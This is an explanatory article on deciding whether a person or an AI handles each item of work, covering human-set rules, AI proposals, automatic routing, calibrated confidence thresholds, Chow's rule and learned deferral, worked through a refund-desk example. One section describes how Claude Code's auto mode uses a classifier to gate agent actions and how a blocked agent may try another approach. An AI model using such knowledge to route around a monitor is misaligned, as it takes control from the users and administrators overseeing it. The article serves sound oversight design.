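# Who decides whether a person or an AI does each piece of work: human-set rules, AI proposals and automatic routing

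## Three ways to decide who does what

Many organizations now split one stream of work between people and AI systems. A chatbot answers most customer questions and passes the rest to staff. An IT assistant fixes routine access problems while technicians take the complicated tickets, and a fraud screen clears ordinary transactions and forwards the uncertain ones to analysts. *Learning When to Automate* (2026), a paper on managing such mixed services, gives these as typical cases and notes that replacing people entirely is often undesirable. Organizations therefore need a way to decide which cases go to whom, and they need to design it separately from the AI, because a company with a good model and good staff can still do badly if it sends each of them the wrong cases.

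People can divide the work between themselves and the AI beforehand with a rule, have the AI propose a division that they approve or refuse, or let the AI sort cases as they come in. The choice affects how many mistakes get through, how long customers wait, and whether anyone can still move work between people and the AI once the arrangement is established.

### Basic terms and a refund desk

An *item* is one unit of work, such as an insurance claim, an X-ray image, or an action that an AI agent proposes to take. The *allocation* is the decision about whether a person or an AI handles the item. An *allocation policy* is a standing rule, written or approved by people, that sets the allocation for classes of items, such as "a person handles every claim above $5,000". The *router* is the component that assigns each item. It may be a few lines of code that look up the policy, or a trained model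 that makes the allocation based on the item's contents.

Most routers use a confidence score, an estimate of the probability that the AI's answer is correct. The AI gives this score with its answer, and the router sends the item to a person if the score is below a *threshold*. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, describes a basic version of this policy, which accepts the AI's finished result if the score is at or above the threshold and otherwise sends it to human review. Here the AI has already done the work when the router acts, so moving the threshold changes who makes the final decision about a result but doesn't change the result the AI produced.

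A policy can also combine several thresholds. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) describes one that lets the AI proceed only if its confidence is high enough, the risk is low enough and the answer has sufficient authority behind it. If authorities conflict, the item is no longer handled automatically, however confident the model is. At a refund desk, such a conflict might be two return policies that contradict each other.

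*Escalation* means sending an item from the AI to a person. Software architects sometimes use the word more broadly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also uses it for sending an item to another AI agent with more permissions or to an external workflow. Under that paper's definition, the AI's work stops until the answer arrives, so escalating an item delays the work as well as taking a reviewer's attention.

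A threshold is only as reliable as the scores it is applied to. Scores are *calibrated* when stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so that items scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If the model is overconfident, items scored 0.9 might be right only 75% of the time, and a threshold that looked strict would let them all through, including the quarter that are wrong. Even calibrated scores can't identify which items are wrong. If 1,000 items each have a calibrated score of 0.80, a manager can expect about 200 errors but can't tell from the scores where they are.

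Suppose a company's refund desk gets 10,000 requests a week and must approve or refuse each one. A human review costs $4. A wrong decision costs $40, whoever made it. Reviewers are right 97% of the time, and the team can review 2,000 items a week. The AI's confidence is calibrated and falls into four groups: 0.99 on 6,000 requests, 0.95 on 1,500, 0.80 on another 1,500, and 0.60 on the remaining 1,000. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out the cost of running the AI.)

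The 97% is somewhat doubtful because it is based on the assumption that reviewers are equally good on every request, but a router sends them only selected requests. *READY or Not* points out that the cases sent to reviewers under a more selective policy may be systematically harder, so changing the threshold can change the success rate of human review.

### The three designs

Under a **human-set rule**, the manager of the refund desk writes the policy and the router applies it. The rule might be that the AI decides every request it scores at 0.90 or above, except those over $500, and people decide the rest. The right threshold depends on the cost of a review and the cost of an error. Anyone who knows a request's score and amount can predict who will decide it. The AI still has some influence over who decides, because it produces the score.

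With an **AI proposal**, the AI examines incoming or past requests and suggests which ones it should handle and which should go to people. A person then accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. Approval can cover a single request, a day's batch or a standing policy. At the refund desk, approving each request separately would mean 10,000 approvals a week, whereas approving a policy takes one afternoon, and the desk then runs much as it would under a rule the manager had written. A manager who agrees that the AI should take the 6,000 requests it is surest about has approved the allocation but has not checked any of the refunds.

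With **automatic routing**, software allocates each task and no person is involved in the decision. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a simple version. When a task arrives, a controller chooses "automate" or "escalate" based on the length of the human queue, the AI's current reliability and the task's risk score. The same request can therefore go to a reviewer when the queue is short and to the AI when it is long. More elaborate routers learn from past errors by both the AI and the reviewers to predict which will do better on a given item.

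With both a human-set rule and an automatic router, software assigns every item without anyone approving it, so the two can look the same from outside. They differ in where the standard comes from. A person chose the 0.90 in the manager's rule and can read, defend or remove it, while a learned router may contain no such written standard.

### Where the question came from

The problem is older than AI, and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call it *function allocation*. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, defines this as the design decision about which functions humans perform and which machines perform. The classic starting point is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), a report on air traffic control by ten psychologists. It listed people as better at improvisation,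 inductive reasoning and judgment, and the machines of the day as better at speed, repetition and deduction. Matching functions to such a list produces a static division, in which each function has one permanent owner. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, described a finer scale with ten levels of automation. In the simplified version that Inagaki reprints, the person does everything at level 1; at level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves; at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto; at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person; and at level 10 it ignores the person. The person keeps final authority up to level 5. When the scale is applied to the allocation decision itself, an AI proposal is at level 5 and automatic routing is at level 7 or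 above.

Neither the list nor the scale settled when control should pass between person and machine. Airline pilots usually steer the aircraft themselves at takeoff, often give both lateral and vertical navigation to the automation while cruising, and may take one of them back for the descent, so no fixed division would suit a whole flight. In a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois, which began producing ideas for a more flexible division in 1974, researchers saw pilot and computer choose sensible but conflicting actions and began to ask why a function needed a single owner. That led to adaptive automation, in which control shifts with events, workload or performance, and to an argument over who may invoke the shift. As Inagaki observes, designers can write the conditions as if-then rules, which a computer could in principle carry out alone. But computers fail, and having to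 monitor the computer's switching gives a person extra work. Many designers also held that, on principle, people should have final authority. William Rouse, one of the first to work on adaptive systems, replied that people who most need help have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Experiments have favored each side under different conditions, and Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, still listed the question as unresolved.

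### Three powers

People tend to lump several powers together as "control", and the old dispute about invoking automation concerned only one of them. Writing the rule means setting a standard in advance for a whole class of items. Judging the single item means deciding where a particular request goes when it comes up. Changing the rule means altering the standard later, which includes taking a class of work away from the AI. In a small firm one manager may hold all three powers. In larger systems they become separated, and people can lose one while keeping another without much noticing.

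Surveys about delegation can easily overlook the third power. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) asked American crowd workers how much AI involvement they wanted in 100 tasks, on a four-option scale from "human only" to "AI only". Respondents mostly wanted the person to lead and the AI to assist, and on average they did not prefer full automation for any task. The results are weak evidence of what people would choose today, because each version of the survey collected only about five answers per task and AI has changed since 2019. The options are more relevant here, because they describe who leads the work but leave out who may later move a task from one option to another.

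Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, close that gap for research teams. They distinguish between an activity, the actor who performs it and the authority to make consequential decisions about it. Reassigning work or changing an authorization rule is, in their account, also an action that someone must have authority over. Similarly, if a company never says who may change the threshold at its refund desk, whoever has access to the settings gets that power by default.

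Responsibility can be separated from authority in the same way. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) distinguishes assignment (who performs a task) from responsibility (who answers for the outcome) and authority (who controls how the task gets done, including who does it). It describes a double bind in which one party answers for a result but another party's authority limits what the first can do about it. A supervisor is in this position if they must explain every wrong refund but have to ask an engineering team to change the threshold. The paper also calls a system *adaptable* if a person tells it when to change while it is running, and *adaptive* if it triggers the change itself.

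| Design | Writing the rule | Judging the single item | Changing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-set rule | People | The router, within the rule; the AI supplies the score | People |
| AI proposal | The AI drafts, a person approves | A person, if approval is item by item; otherwise the router, under the approved policy | A person, who may act on a new AI proposal |
| Automatic routing | Developers set the goal and the training data; there may be no readable rule | The AI router | Whoever can retrain, adjust or switch off the router; also the router itself, if it keeps learning |

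The table records formal powers, which may mean little in practice. Zheng and colleagues note that an actor can steer a decision it has no right to approve by selecting which options and evidence to present. This is the weakness of the middle row, because approval gives a person real control only if they can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and refuse. The last entry in the bottom row is doubtful, because a refund manager without the data or engineers to retrain a router gains little from the right to do so.

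### Layered systems

Working systems often combine these designs. A well-documented example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the decision is whether a person must review each action, such as editing a file or running a command, before the agent takes it. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* gives a fixed order for making this decision in auto mode. Rules that people have written come first and, with some exceptions, immediately determine whether to allow the action, refuse it, or ask the user. Next, the system approves most read-only actions and most edits inside the user's working folder. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that reviews the action in the user's place and by default blocks things like mass deletion of cloud storage. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach without waiting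 for a person, while the user gets a notification and may approve a retry.

Human-set rules do not always override automatic routing. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that such rules would let commands skip the classifier entirely. Narrower allow rules still apply, and Claude Code restores the suspended ones when the user leaves auto mode.

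The agent can also propose a plan for the user to approve. In plan mode, it studies the code and writes the plan, and it ordinarily cannot edit the source until the user approves. When approving the plan, the user also chooses whether to review each later edit by hand or let auto mode take over, so one keystroke can allocate hundreds of items that nobody has seen yet.

Users can also state limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to push code to a shared repository. The classifier treats such a limit as a reason to block an action, but doesn't store it as a rule. It rereads the conversation at every check, so the limit can be lost if the software condenses a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule.

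Several parties can change the arrangement. A user can switch modes during a session, an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organization, and Anthropic can turn it off from its own servers. Auto mode also pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, and the user then sees prompts again. The user cannot configure either limit.

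## Writing a rule that people set and an AI applies

A manager writing an allocation policy for the refund desk has to settle five things in order: which requests always go to a person, what a review and an error cost, whether the AI's scores are reliable, where to set the threshold, and how to fit the reviews to the available staff. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty is in getting the numbers that go into it.

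### Items that always go to a person

Some rules ignore the AI's score and send an item to a person because of the item's category (a complaint that mentions an injury), its amount (a refund over $500) or its reversibility (deleting a customer's records, which nobody can undo). The manager writes these rules first and the router checks them first, so these items go to a person even if they have a high score.

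Rules like these work better than a score when anyone can see the stakes by looking at the item, such as the amount on a refund request. Reversibility is harder to judge, because people can only reverse an error that somebody notices. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will often complain, while one who wrongly receives a refund has little reason to. This is a reason to check approvals more closely than refusals, even if the two errors cost the same at first.

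They also help with items unlike those the AI learned from, where its scores are least reliable. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that uses weather and river-flow records to predict whether the Columbia River is warm enough on a given day to harm salmon. One of their rules sends a day to a reviewer if its readings are farther from the training data than those of 95% of the training days. When they applied the model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the station. The distance rule flagged every day at all ten. A rule based on the model's confidence sent only 8% to 36% of days to a reviewer and was never the cheapest option. But because the distance rule flagged everything, it wouldn't help a short-staffed team decide which days to check first.

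A category rule can also assign a class of items to the AI outright. Such a permission can be too broad, as are the allow rules that Claude Code suspends in auto mode.

### What a review and an error cost

Most of the cost of a review is the reviewer's time. The refund desk's $4 is six minutes at $40 an hour. If customers are waiting, the manager should add something for the delay.

The cost of an error is harder to estimate than the cost of a review. For online content moderation, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, multiplied review time by the hourly wage to get the cost of a review. To estimate the cost of an error, they had to forecast how much future revenue a platform would lose when customers left over uncaught mistakes.

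A single figure for the harm of an error can also hide a large difference between missed cases and false alarms. In the river study, missing a dangerously warm day counts as 100 reviews, while a false alarm counts as three. Yu and colleagues call these figures illustrative, and a refund desk's first estimates would be illustrative too. When the two figures are this unequal, the company should first consider changing the AI's answers. A fully automatic policy that raised the alarm at a lower probability had a loss equal to 0.596 reviews per day. Two policies that used hand-crafted formulas to choose days for review did worse, with losses of 0.814 and 1.244.

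### Checking the scores

To check the scores, the manager needs several hundred past requests with known correct answers. The manager groups these requests by score, then checks whether accuracy rises with the score and whether each group's accuracy matches its stated score.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows why the order matters. If the AI does better in some band of scores than above it, raising the threshold can make its remaining decisions worse. A model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways passed a check for such bands. With a threshold of 0.6, it kept 8% of the cases and got 86% right. With a threshold of 0.95, it kept 0.9% and got 98.6% right. A model that predicted film ratings failed the check when Doku trained it on early ratings and tested it on later ones. Withholding the least certain 10% of predictions reduced the average error slightly, but withholding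 25% left it higher than withholding none. The confidence score measured how much data the model had, which was a poor guide to whether tastes had changed. A manager should therefore run the check on recent requests.

If the AI's confidence scores rank its work correctly but are too high or too low, the manager can recalibrate by replacing each score with the accuracy the AI has achieved at that score. AI agents often need this correction. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking but consistently too high to read as a probability. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents working on long tasks reported an average confidence of 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but succeeded only 31% of the time.

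The size and direction of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy depend on the model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several models on a chart-reading quiz. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated 98% confidence on average and got 84% right, while Claude Fable 5 stated 89% and got 97% right. The same confidence threshold would be too lenient for Gemini and too strict for Claude. More accurate models aren't always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence gives a score of 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The most accurate model did not have the best score, and one of Google's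 newest models had the worst, at 0.367. A manager should compare confidence with accuracy again whenever the supplier changes the model.

Averages can hide errors that cancel out. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) inferred from GPT-5-mini's behavior that its average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 points too low for some groups of loan applications and up to 27 points too high for some groups of Wikipedia comments.

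Rare cases are the worst affected. If 1% of refund requests are fraudulent, an AI that approves every request with a score of 0.99 is perfectly calibrated but never catches a fraud. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, found a similar problem on 15 datasets. They tested a method that gives a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The method could meet that target overall while including the right answer for under 1% of the rare, costly cases. Setting a separate cutoff for each class raised the rate for the rare class by 62 percentage points on average.

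### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the AI is right about an item with probability p and a reviewer is right with probability q. A review costs R and an error costs E. If the AI decides, the expected cost is (1 − p) × E. If a person decides, the company pays for the review and still risks the reviewer's error, so the expected cost is R + (1 − q) × E. The item should go to a person when

(1 − p) × E > R + (1 − q) × E,

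which simplifies to

p < q − R/E.

If reviewers never err, q is 1 and the threshold is 1 − R/E. At the refund desk, that would be 1 − 4/40 = 0.90, but the desk's reviewers are right only 97% of the time, so the threshold is 0.87. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, with calibrated scores and perfect reviewers, 1 − R/E is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost.

This is a version of *Chow's rule*, named after C. K. Chow, who studied when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with deriving two versions in 1957, one with a fixed penalty for each refusal and one with a cap on how many inputs the system may refuse. Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), gives a general relation between error and refusal rates. At the refund desk, declining to classify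 a case costs $5.20, which is $4 for the review plus $1.20 for the 3% chance that the reviewer makes a $40 mistake.

| AI's score | Requests per week | Cost per request if the AI decides | Cost per request if a person decides | Saved by a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6,000 | $0.40 | $5.20 | −$4.80 |
| 0.95 | 1,500 | $2.00 | $5.20 | −$3.20 |
| 0.80 | 1,500 | $8.00 | $5.20 | $2.80 |
| 0.60 | 1,000 | $16.00 | $5.20 | $10.80 |

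If the AI decides everything, it makes 835 errors a week, which cost $33,400. If people decide everything and staff are unlimited, the desk pays $40,000 for reviews and $12,000 for the reviewers' 300 errors, a total of $52,000. Under the 0.87 rule, people take the bottom two groups and the AI takes the rest, which costs $18,400. A threshold of 0.90 would give the same result, because no requests score between 0.87 and 0.90.

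What matters is whether the probability is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The manager should therefore collect most of the test cases near the threshold. A fair number are needed, because a measured accuracy of 90% is uncertain by about six points either way with 100 cases in a group, and by about three with 400.

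If the two kinds of error have different costs, the rule needs two thresholds. If a wrong approval costs $20 and a wrong refusal costs $80, reviewers who make no mistakes should check approvals scored below 0.80 and refusals scored below 0.95. With the river study's costs, a reviewer should check days the model labels "safe" with less than 99% confidence and days it labels "dangerous" with less than 67% confidence.

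The formula also gives a reason to doubt the rule that a person handles every refund over $500. If a wrong decision on such a request costs $500 and the AI's score is 0.99, leaving it to the AI costs $5 on average. A review costs $19 on average, which is $4 plus a 3% chance of losing $500. Reviewers would have to be right more than 99.8% of the time on these requests for a review to cost less than the AI's decision. A company may still want the rule because it doesn't trust the 0.99, because its reviewers take more care over large sums, or because it wants a named person to be accountable for them. It should decide which of these reasons it has, because only the first two are about accuracy, and it can test both.

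### Fitting the rule to the staff

The 0.87 rule requires 2,500 reviews a week, but the team can do only 2,000. Yu and colleagues prove that the cheapest response is to rank items by the expected savings from a review, then review as many as possible from the top. The refund team therefore reviews all 1,000 requests scored at 0.60 and 1,000 of the 1,500 scored at 0.80. The AI decides the other 500, and the weekly cost rises to $19,800.

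Each of the next 500 reviews would save $2.80 after its $4 cost, so the manager could pay up to $6.80 per review in overtime for them. After that, the team would start on requests scored at 0.95 and lose $3.20 on each. Each additional review is worth no more than the one before, and Yu and colleagues prove this for the general case.

The team still needs a way to pick 1,000 of the 1,500 requests with the same score. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, show that choosing at random among items exactly at the cutoff is optimal if nothing else distinguishes them. Refund requests also differ in amount, so the team could take the largest first. This fixed cap suits a steady week. A different design would adjust the threshold to the length of the queue.

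### A test in content moderation

Bachar and colleagues tested cost-aware escalation on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. Nine language models, seven of them for the texts, judged whether the content fell into categories such as hate or violence. A simpler statistical model then estimated whether each judgment was right from the probabilities behind the language model's answer, its stated confidence, and whether it had marked the evidence or policy as inconclusive. The researchers set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an error, chose the escalation threshold that minimized cost on validation data, and kept it fixed for the test.

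They compared this predictor with rules that use only the language model's answer probabilities. On the texts judged by GPT-4o-mini, the best of these rules sent 331 items to people, while the predictor sent 148. The reported cost fell from $132 to $38. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reviews fell from 315 to 227 and the cost from $122 to $77. On videos, the cost fell from $37 to $22 for GPT-4o-mini but did not fall for two of the open models.

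The dollar figures make escalation look better than it was. The study's formula adds the cost of each missed error and subtracts the cost of each error a reviewer catches, so every catch counts twice. Trusting GPT-4o-mini on every text cost $127 for 150 errors, or about $0.85 each. A review costs 0.64 times as much, or about $0.54, so the 148 reviews alone would cost $80, more than double the reported total. The double counting also raises the apparent best threshold. The study's best thresholds were near 0.5, while the derivation above gives 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

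The better evidence for the predictor is that, given one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o-mini, it ranked the right one higher 93% of the time, compared with 84% for the simple rules. This matters a lot when reviews are so expensive, because at a cost ratio of 0.64, at least 64% of the reviewed items have to be real errors for the reviews to pay for themselves. The best simple rule sent 331 items to people when the test contained only 150 errors, so it was bound to lose money. The predictor sent 148 items, of which only 95 had to be errors to cover the cost.

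In some cases even the predictor cost more than no review. On videos judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, it cost $45, compared with $42 for trusting every answer. The formula favors escalation, so the real loss was larger. Anyone copying the method should calculate the cost of full automation first.

### How wrong scores and wrong prices move the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if the AI's scores are too high by a constant amount, the effective threshold falls by the same amount. Suppose the refund AI overstates its accuracy by 0.10. The 0.87 threshold then works like one of 0.77. The AI gives requests that deserve 0.80 a score of 0.90 and decides them itself, and the weekly cost rises from $18,400 to $22,600. Reviewers see only 1,000 requests a week, which a manager might easily mistake for an efficiency gain. If the scores are 0.10 too low, the rule requires 4,000 reviews a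 week, twice what the team can do, and would cost $23,200 even with enough staff.

Misjudging the cost of an error has the same effect. If the manager thinks an error costs $20 when it really costs $40, the formula gives 0.97 − 0.20 = 0.77, the same effective threshold as with the overconfident AI, and the same $22,600. An estimate of $400 gives 0.96 and the same $23,200 as the underconfident AI. But because the refund desk's scores fall into four groups, any estimate from about $24 to $200 sends the same requests to people. A desk with more evenly spread scores would lose a little with each step away from the right threshold.

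Costs also determine whether review is worthwhile. Yu and colleagues varied the cost of missing a warm day while keeping the cost of a review at 1. Their main review policy was slightly more expensive than plain automation when a miss cost 5, but 19% cheaper when a miss cost 10 and 78% cheaper when it cost 100. Singh and colleagues recommend calculating a break-even price for reviews, which is the error cost that reviews avoid divided by the number of reviews. For the refund desk's 2,500 reviews, this is $10 per review after allowing for reviewers' mistakes. That figure is an average, and reviewing the requests scored at 0.80 loses money once a review costs more than $6.80.

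Managers are most likely to assume the reviewers' accuracy, rather than any other input, without measuring it. For requests scored at 0.80, a review is worthwhile only if reviewers are right more than 90% of the time on those requests, and a 97% average across all requests doesn't establish that. In the river study, the policy weighted misses heavily, so it sent many days for review on which the model was probably right, and the model was in fact right on 93% of the days sent. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time therefore made the combined system less accurate than the model alone (91.3% compared with 92.7%), while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised accuracy to 93.6%.

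### Arguments for and against fixed rules

A fixed rule puts the company's priorities in writing. A finance director can dispute the claim that an error costs ten times as much as a review, and the manager can work out the effect of a different figure. Written figures look more certain than they are, but a router that learned its trade-offs from data also depends on somebody's choice of what counts as a costly error, and that choice is harder to find.

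Fixed rules are also predictable, so the manager can use last week's scores to estimate how many reviews next week will bring. This depends on applying the threshold in code, which needs no training or special prompting to compare two numbers. If the manager describes the costs to the AI and lets it decide when to escalate, the result depends on the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models an accuracy figure for each case and measured how high it had to be before the model usually acted alone. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, while two models usually escalated whatever the figure. When the researchers told a small Qwen model that an error cost four times as much as escalating, the share of its escalation decisions that were correct rose only from 62% to 64%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 79%. Training on worked cost calculations raised it to nearly 100%,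 but only when the prompt stated how accurate the model's prediction was likely to be.

Customers can also exploit a predictable rule. Someone who learns that a person checks every refund over $500 can ask for $499. The company can respond by having people check a few random requests below the limit.

The most common objection to fixed rules, that they are coarse, has some merit, but more detailed rules don't always reduce losses. A threshold treats all requests scored at 0.80 alike, whether reviewers find them easy or usually get them wrong, whereas some routers model the reviewer's skill on each item. Yu and colleagues trained a model on six kinds of warning signal to predict when the river model would be wrong. It ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did, but its loss was 0.567 per day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule. Because misses were penalized so heavily, it had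 to identify risks of about 1% after training on only 1,195 days, and it sent 44% of days to reviewers, compared with 31% for Chow's rule. Across 12 other prediction models, each approach did better on six. A simple recalibration of the confidence score also did better than the raw score on six of the 12, so a company should probably try that before building anything more complex. If estimation errors remain, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) recommends a separate threshold for each class, which is still a rule that people can read.

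The other serious objection is that people estimate losses badly, and some losses are hard to compare at all, such as a missed tumor and ten minutes of a doctor's time. Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule has the same form whether a company sets a penalty for each refusal, a maximum error rate for the AI's decisions, or a minimum share of items for the AI to handle. In all three cases, the rule ranks the items by risk and gives the AI those below a cutoff. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) similarly replaces estimates of loss with limits on how often the system may refuse. A hospital can therefore start from the error rate it will accept or the number of reviews its staff can do.

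This removes the need to state a price, but the limit still implies one. At the refund desk, a maximum error rate of 1.8% for the AI's decisions produces the same division of work as the $40 estimate. If there were enough staff to review the extra requests, tightening the limit to 1.5% would send about 640 more requests a week to people and lose about $2,100, because the AI was handling those requests more cheaply than reviewers could.

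## Letting the AI decide item by item

The refund desk's threshold of 0.87 accounts for the AI's chance of being right on each request, but it assumes that reviewers have the same 97% chance on all of them. Reviewers find some requests easier than others, and a router that learns from past errors can allow for this, a technique researchers call *learned deferral*. A company can also let a language-model agent judge, while it works, when to hand a case to a person, instead of using a separate router. The agent needs no training data from the company, but it usually has no information about how good the reviewers are.

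### Two kinds of request with the same score

Suppose the 1,500 requests that the refund AI scores at 0.80 consist of 750 damage claims and 750 missing-parcel claims. Damage claims come with photographs, and reviewers decide 98% of them correctly. Missing-parcel claims depend on courier records that reviewers often misread, so reviewers decide only 70% of these claims correctly. The AI decides 80% of each type correctly.

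| Request | Cost if the AI decides | Cost if a person decides | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage claim | 20% × $40 = $8.00 | $4 + 2% × $40 = $4.80 | Person |
| Missing parcel | 20% × $40 = $8.00 | $4 + 30% × $40 = $16.00 | AI |

The 0.87 rule sends all 1,500 to people, which costs $15,600. Leaving them all to the AI costs $12,000. Sending only the damage claims to people costs $9,600 and cuts the desk's reviews from 2,500 a week to 1,750, which the team can do without overtime. The manager wouldn't spot the problem from the reviewers' average accuracy. If they are right about 99% of the time on everything else, their average across all 10,000 requests is still about 97%.

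To allow for such differences, q in the earlier formula becomes a separate figure for each item. An item x should go to a person when

p(x) < q(x) − R/E.

This gives a cutoff of 0.88 for damage claims and 0.60 for missing parcels.

### Training a router on both sets of errors

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a router from examples. Their system has a *classifier*, h, which gives the AI's answer, and a *rejector*, r, which equals 1 if the item goes to the expert and 0 if the AI's answer stands. For an item with correct answer y, on which the expert answered m, the loss is

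1(h(x) ≠ y) if r(x) = 0,

1(m ≠ y) + c if r(x) = 1,

where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in the parentheses is true and 0 if it is false. The constant c is the cost of asking as a share of the cost of an error, which is $4/$40 = 0.10 at the refund desk. Only the party that decides an item can add an error to the total. The classifier therefore loses nothing by being wrong about items that the rejector sends to the expert.

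The best possible classifier gives the most probable answer. If asking the expert carries no penalty, the best possible rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right. If asking carries a penalty c, it defers when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than c, which is the rule derived above for the two kinds of claim.

A computer cannot easily minimize a count of errors directly, so Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother loss. They add "defer" to the classifier's list of possible answers and have the model give every option a score, with the scores adding up to 1. The loss for each training example is

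−log s(y) − 1(m = y) × log s(defer),

where s(y) is the score of the correct answer and s(defer) is the score of deferring. If the expert got the example wrong, only the first term counts, and training raises the score of the correct answer. If the expert got it right, training also raises the score of "defer".

Across many similar examples, these two pressures balance. The score of each answer becomes proportional to its chance of being correct, and the score of "defer" becomes proportional to the expert's chance of being right. For a damage claim where "approve" has an 80% chance of being correct, the scores are 0.404 for approve, 0.101 for refuse and 0.495 for defer, so the claim goes to a person. For a similar missing-parcel claim, the scores are 0.471, 0.118 and 0.412, so the AI approves it. This version adds no penalty for asking a person, but a more general form of the loss can include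 a penalty for every option. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing the loss yields the best possible rule.

A simpler method is to train the classifier alone, train another model to predict when the expert will be right, and compare the two estimates. In theory this leads to the same rule, but the classifier may spend its limited capacity on items the expert would have handled anyway. Mozannar and Sontag ran 200 simulations in which the expert was strong on one of two groups of items and the models could draw only straight boundaries. Joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average when the classifier ignored the examples the expert got right, but the two methods tied with the standard loss.

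On an image-recognition task with a simulated expert and only 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. On about 25,000 tweets that might contain hate speech, the two methods did about equally well. A company with plenty of data and a capable model may therefore gain little from the more elaborate joint training.

### The records a router needs

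Each training record must contain the item, the correct answer and the expert's answer. A refund desk probably has the requests and the reviewers' decisions, but it may have no independent record of the correct decisions. If it used the reviewers' decisions as the correct answers, the reviewers would be right by definition, q would be 1 for every item, and the router would amount to a single threshold of 0.90. The correct answers have to come from another source, such as a senior panel or the courier's later investigation.

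Under the existing rule, reviewers also never see the requests left to the AI, so the company can't learn how accurate they would be on those requests. To find out, it has to send them a random sample. The sample size needed depends on how close reviewers' accuracy is to the break-even level, which is 90% for requests scored at 0.80. If reviewers were 70% accurate on missing-parcel claims, a sample of 100 would measure that to within nine points, enough to show that they fall below break-even. If their true accuracy were 92%, the company would need about 700 claims to distinguish it from 90%.

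A router can be trained even if only some of its training items have expert answers. In one test, Mozannar and Sontag had 50,000 images with no human answers and 5,000 answered by a simulated worker, whose answers were drawn from those of real crowd workers. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when the worker would err, then used its predictions for the other 50,000. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the simulated worker alone, and the AI handled about half of the images.

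A more accurate division of work can still be unfair. In the tweet experiment, the researchers measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English got flagged than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When a separately trained router divided the tweets between them, the gap rose to 0.449. A company therefore has to test the combined system for bias, even if it has already tested the classifier and the expert separately.

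### Turning a discovery into a rule

Once the refund desk knows that its reviewers are weak on missing parcels, the manager can replace the learned router with a written rule that people decide damage claims scored below 0.88 and missing-parcel claims scored below 0.60. In this example the rule saves as much as the router would, and a new employee can read it. The manager could also teach the reviewers to read courier records, whereas a router trained on their old mistakes would keep missing-parcel claims away from them. The training would be cheaper in the long run if it raised their accuracy to 98%.

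The rule requires someone, or something, to tell the two kinds of claim apart. A language model can probably do this if the categories are clear. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave three models cases in which a written policy determined whether they should act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged across cases that called for acting and cases that called for asking, was between 97.3% and 100%. In all six errors, a model asked when it should have acted.

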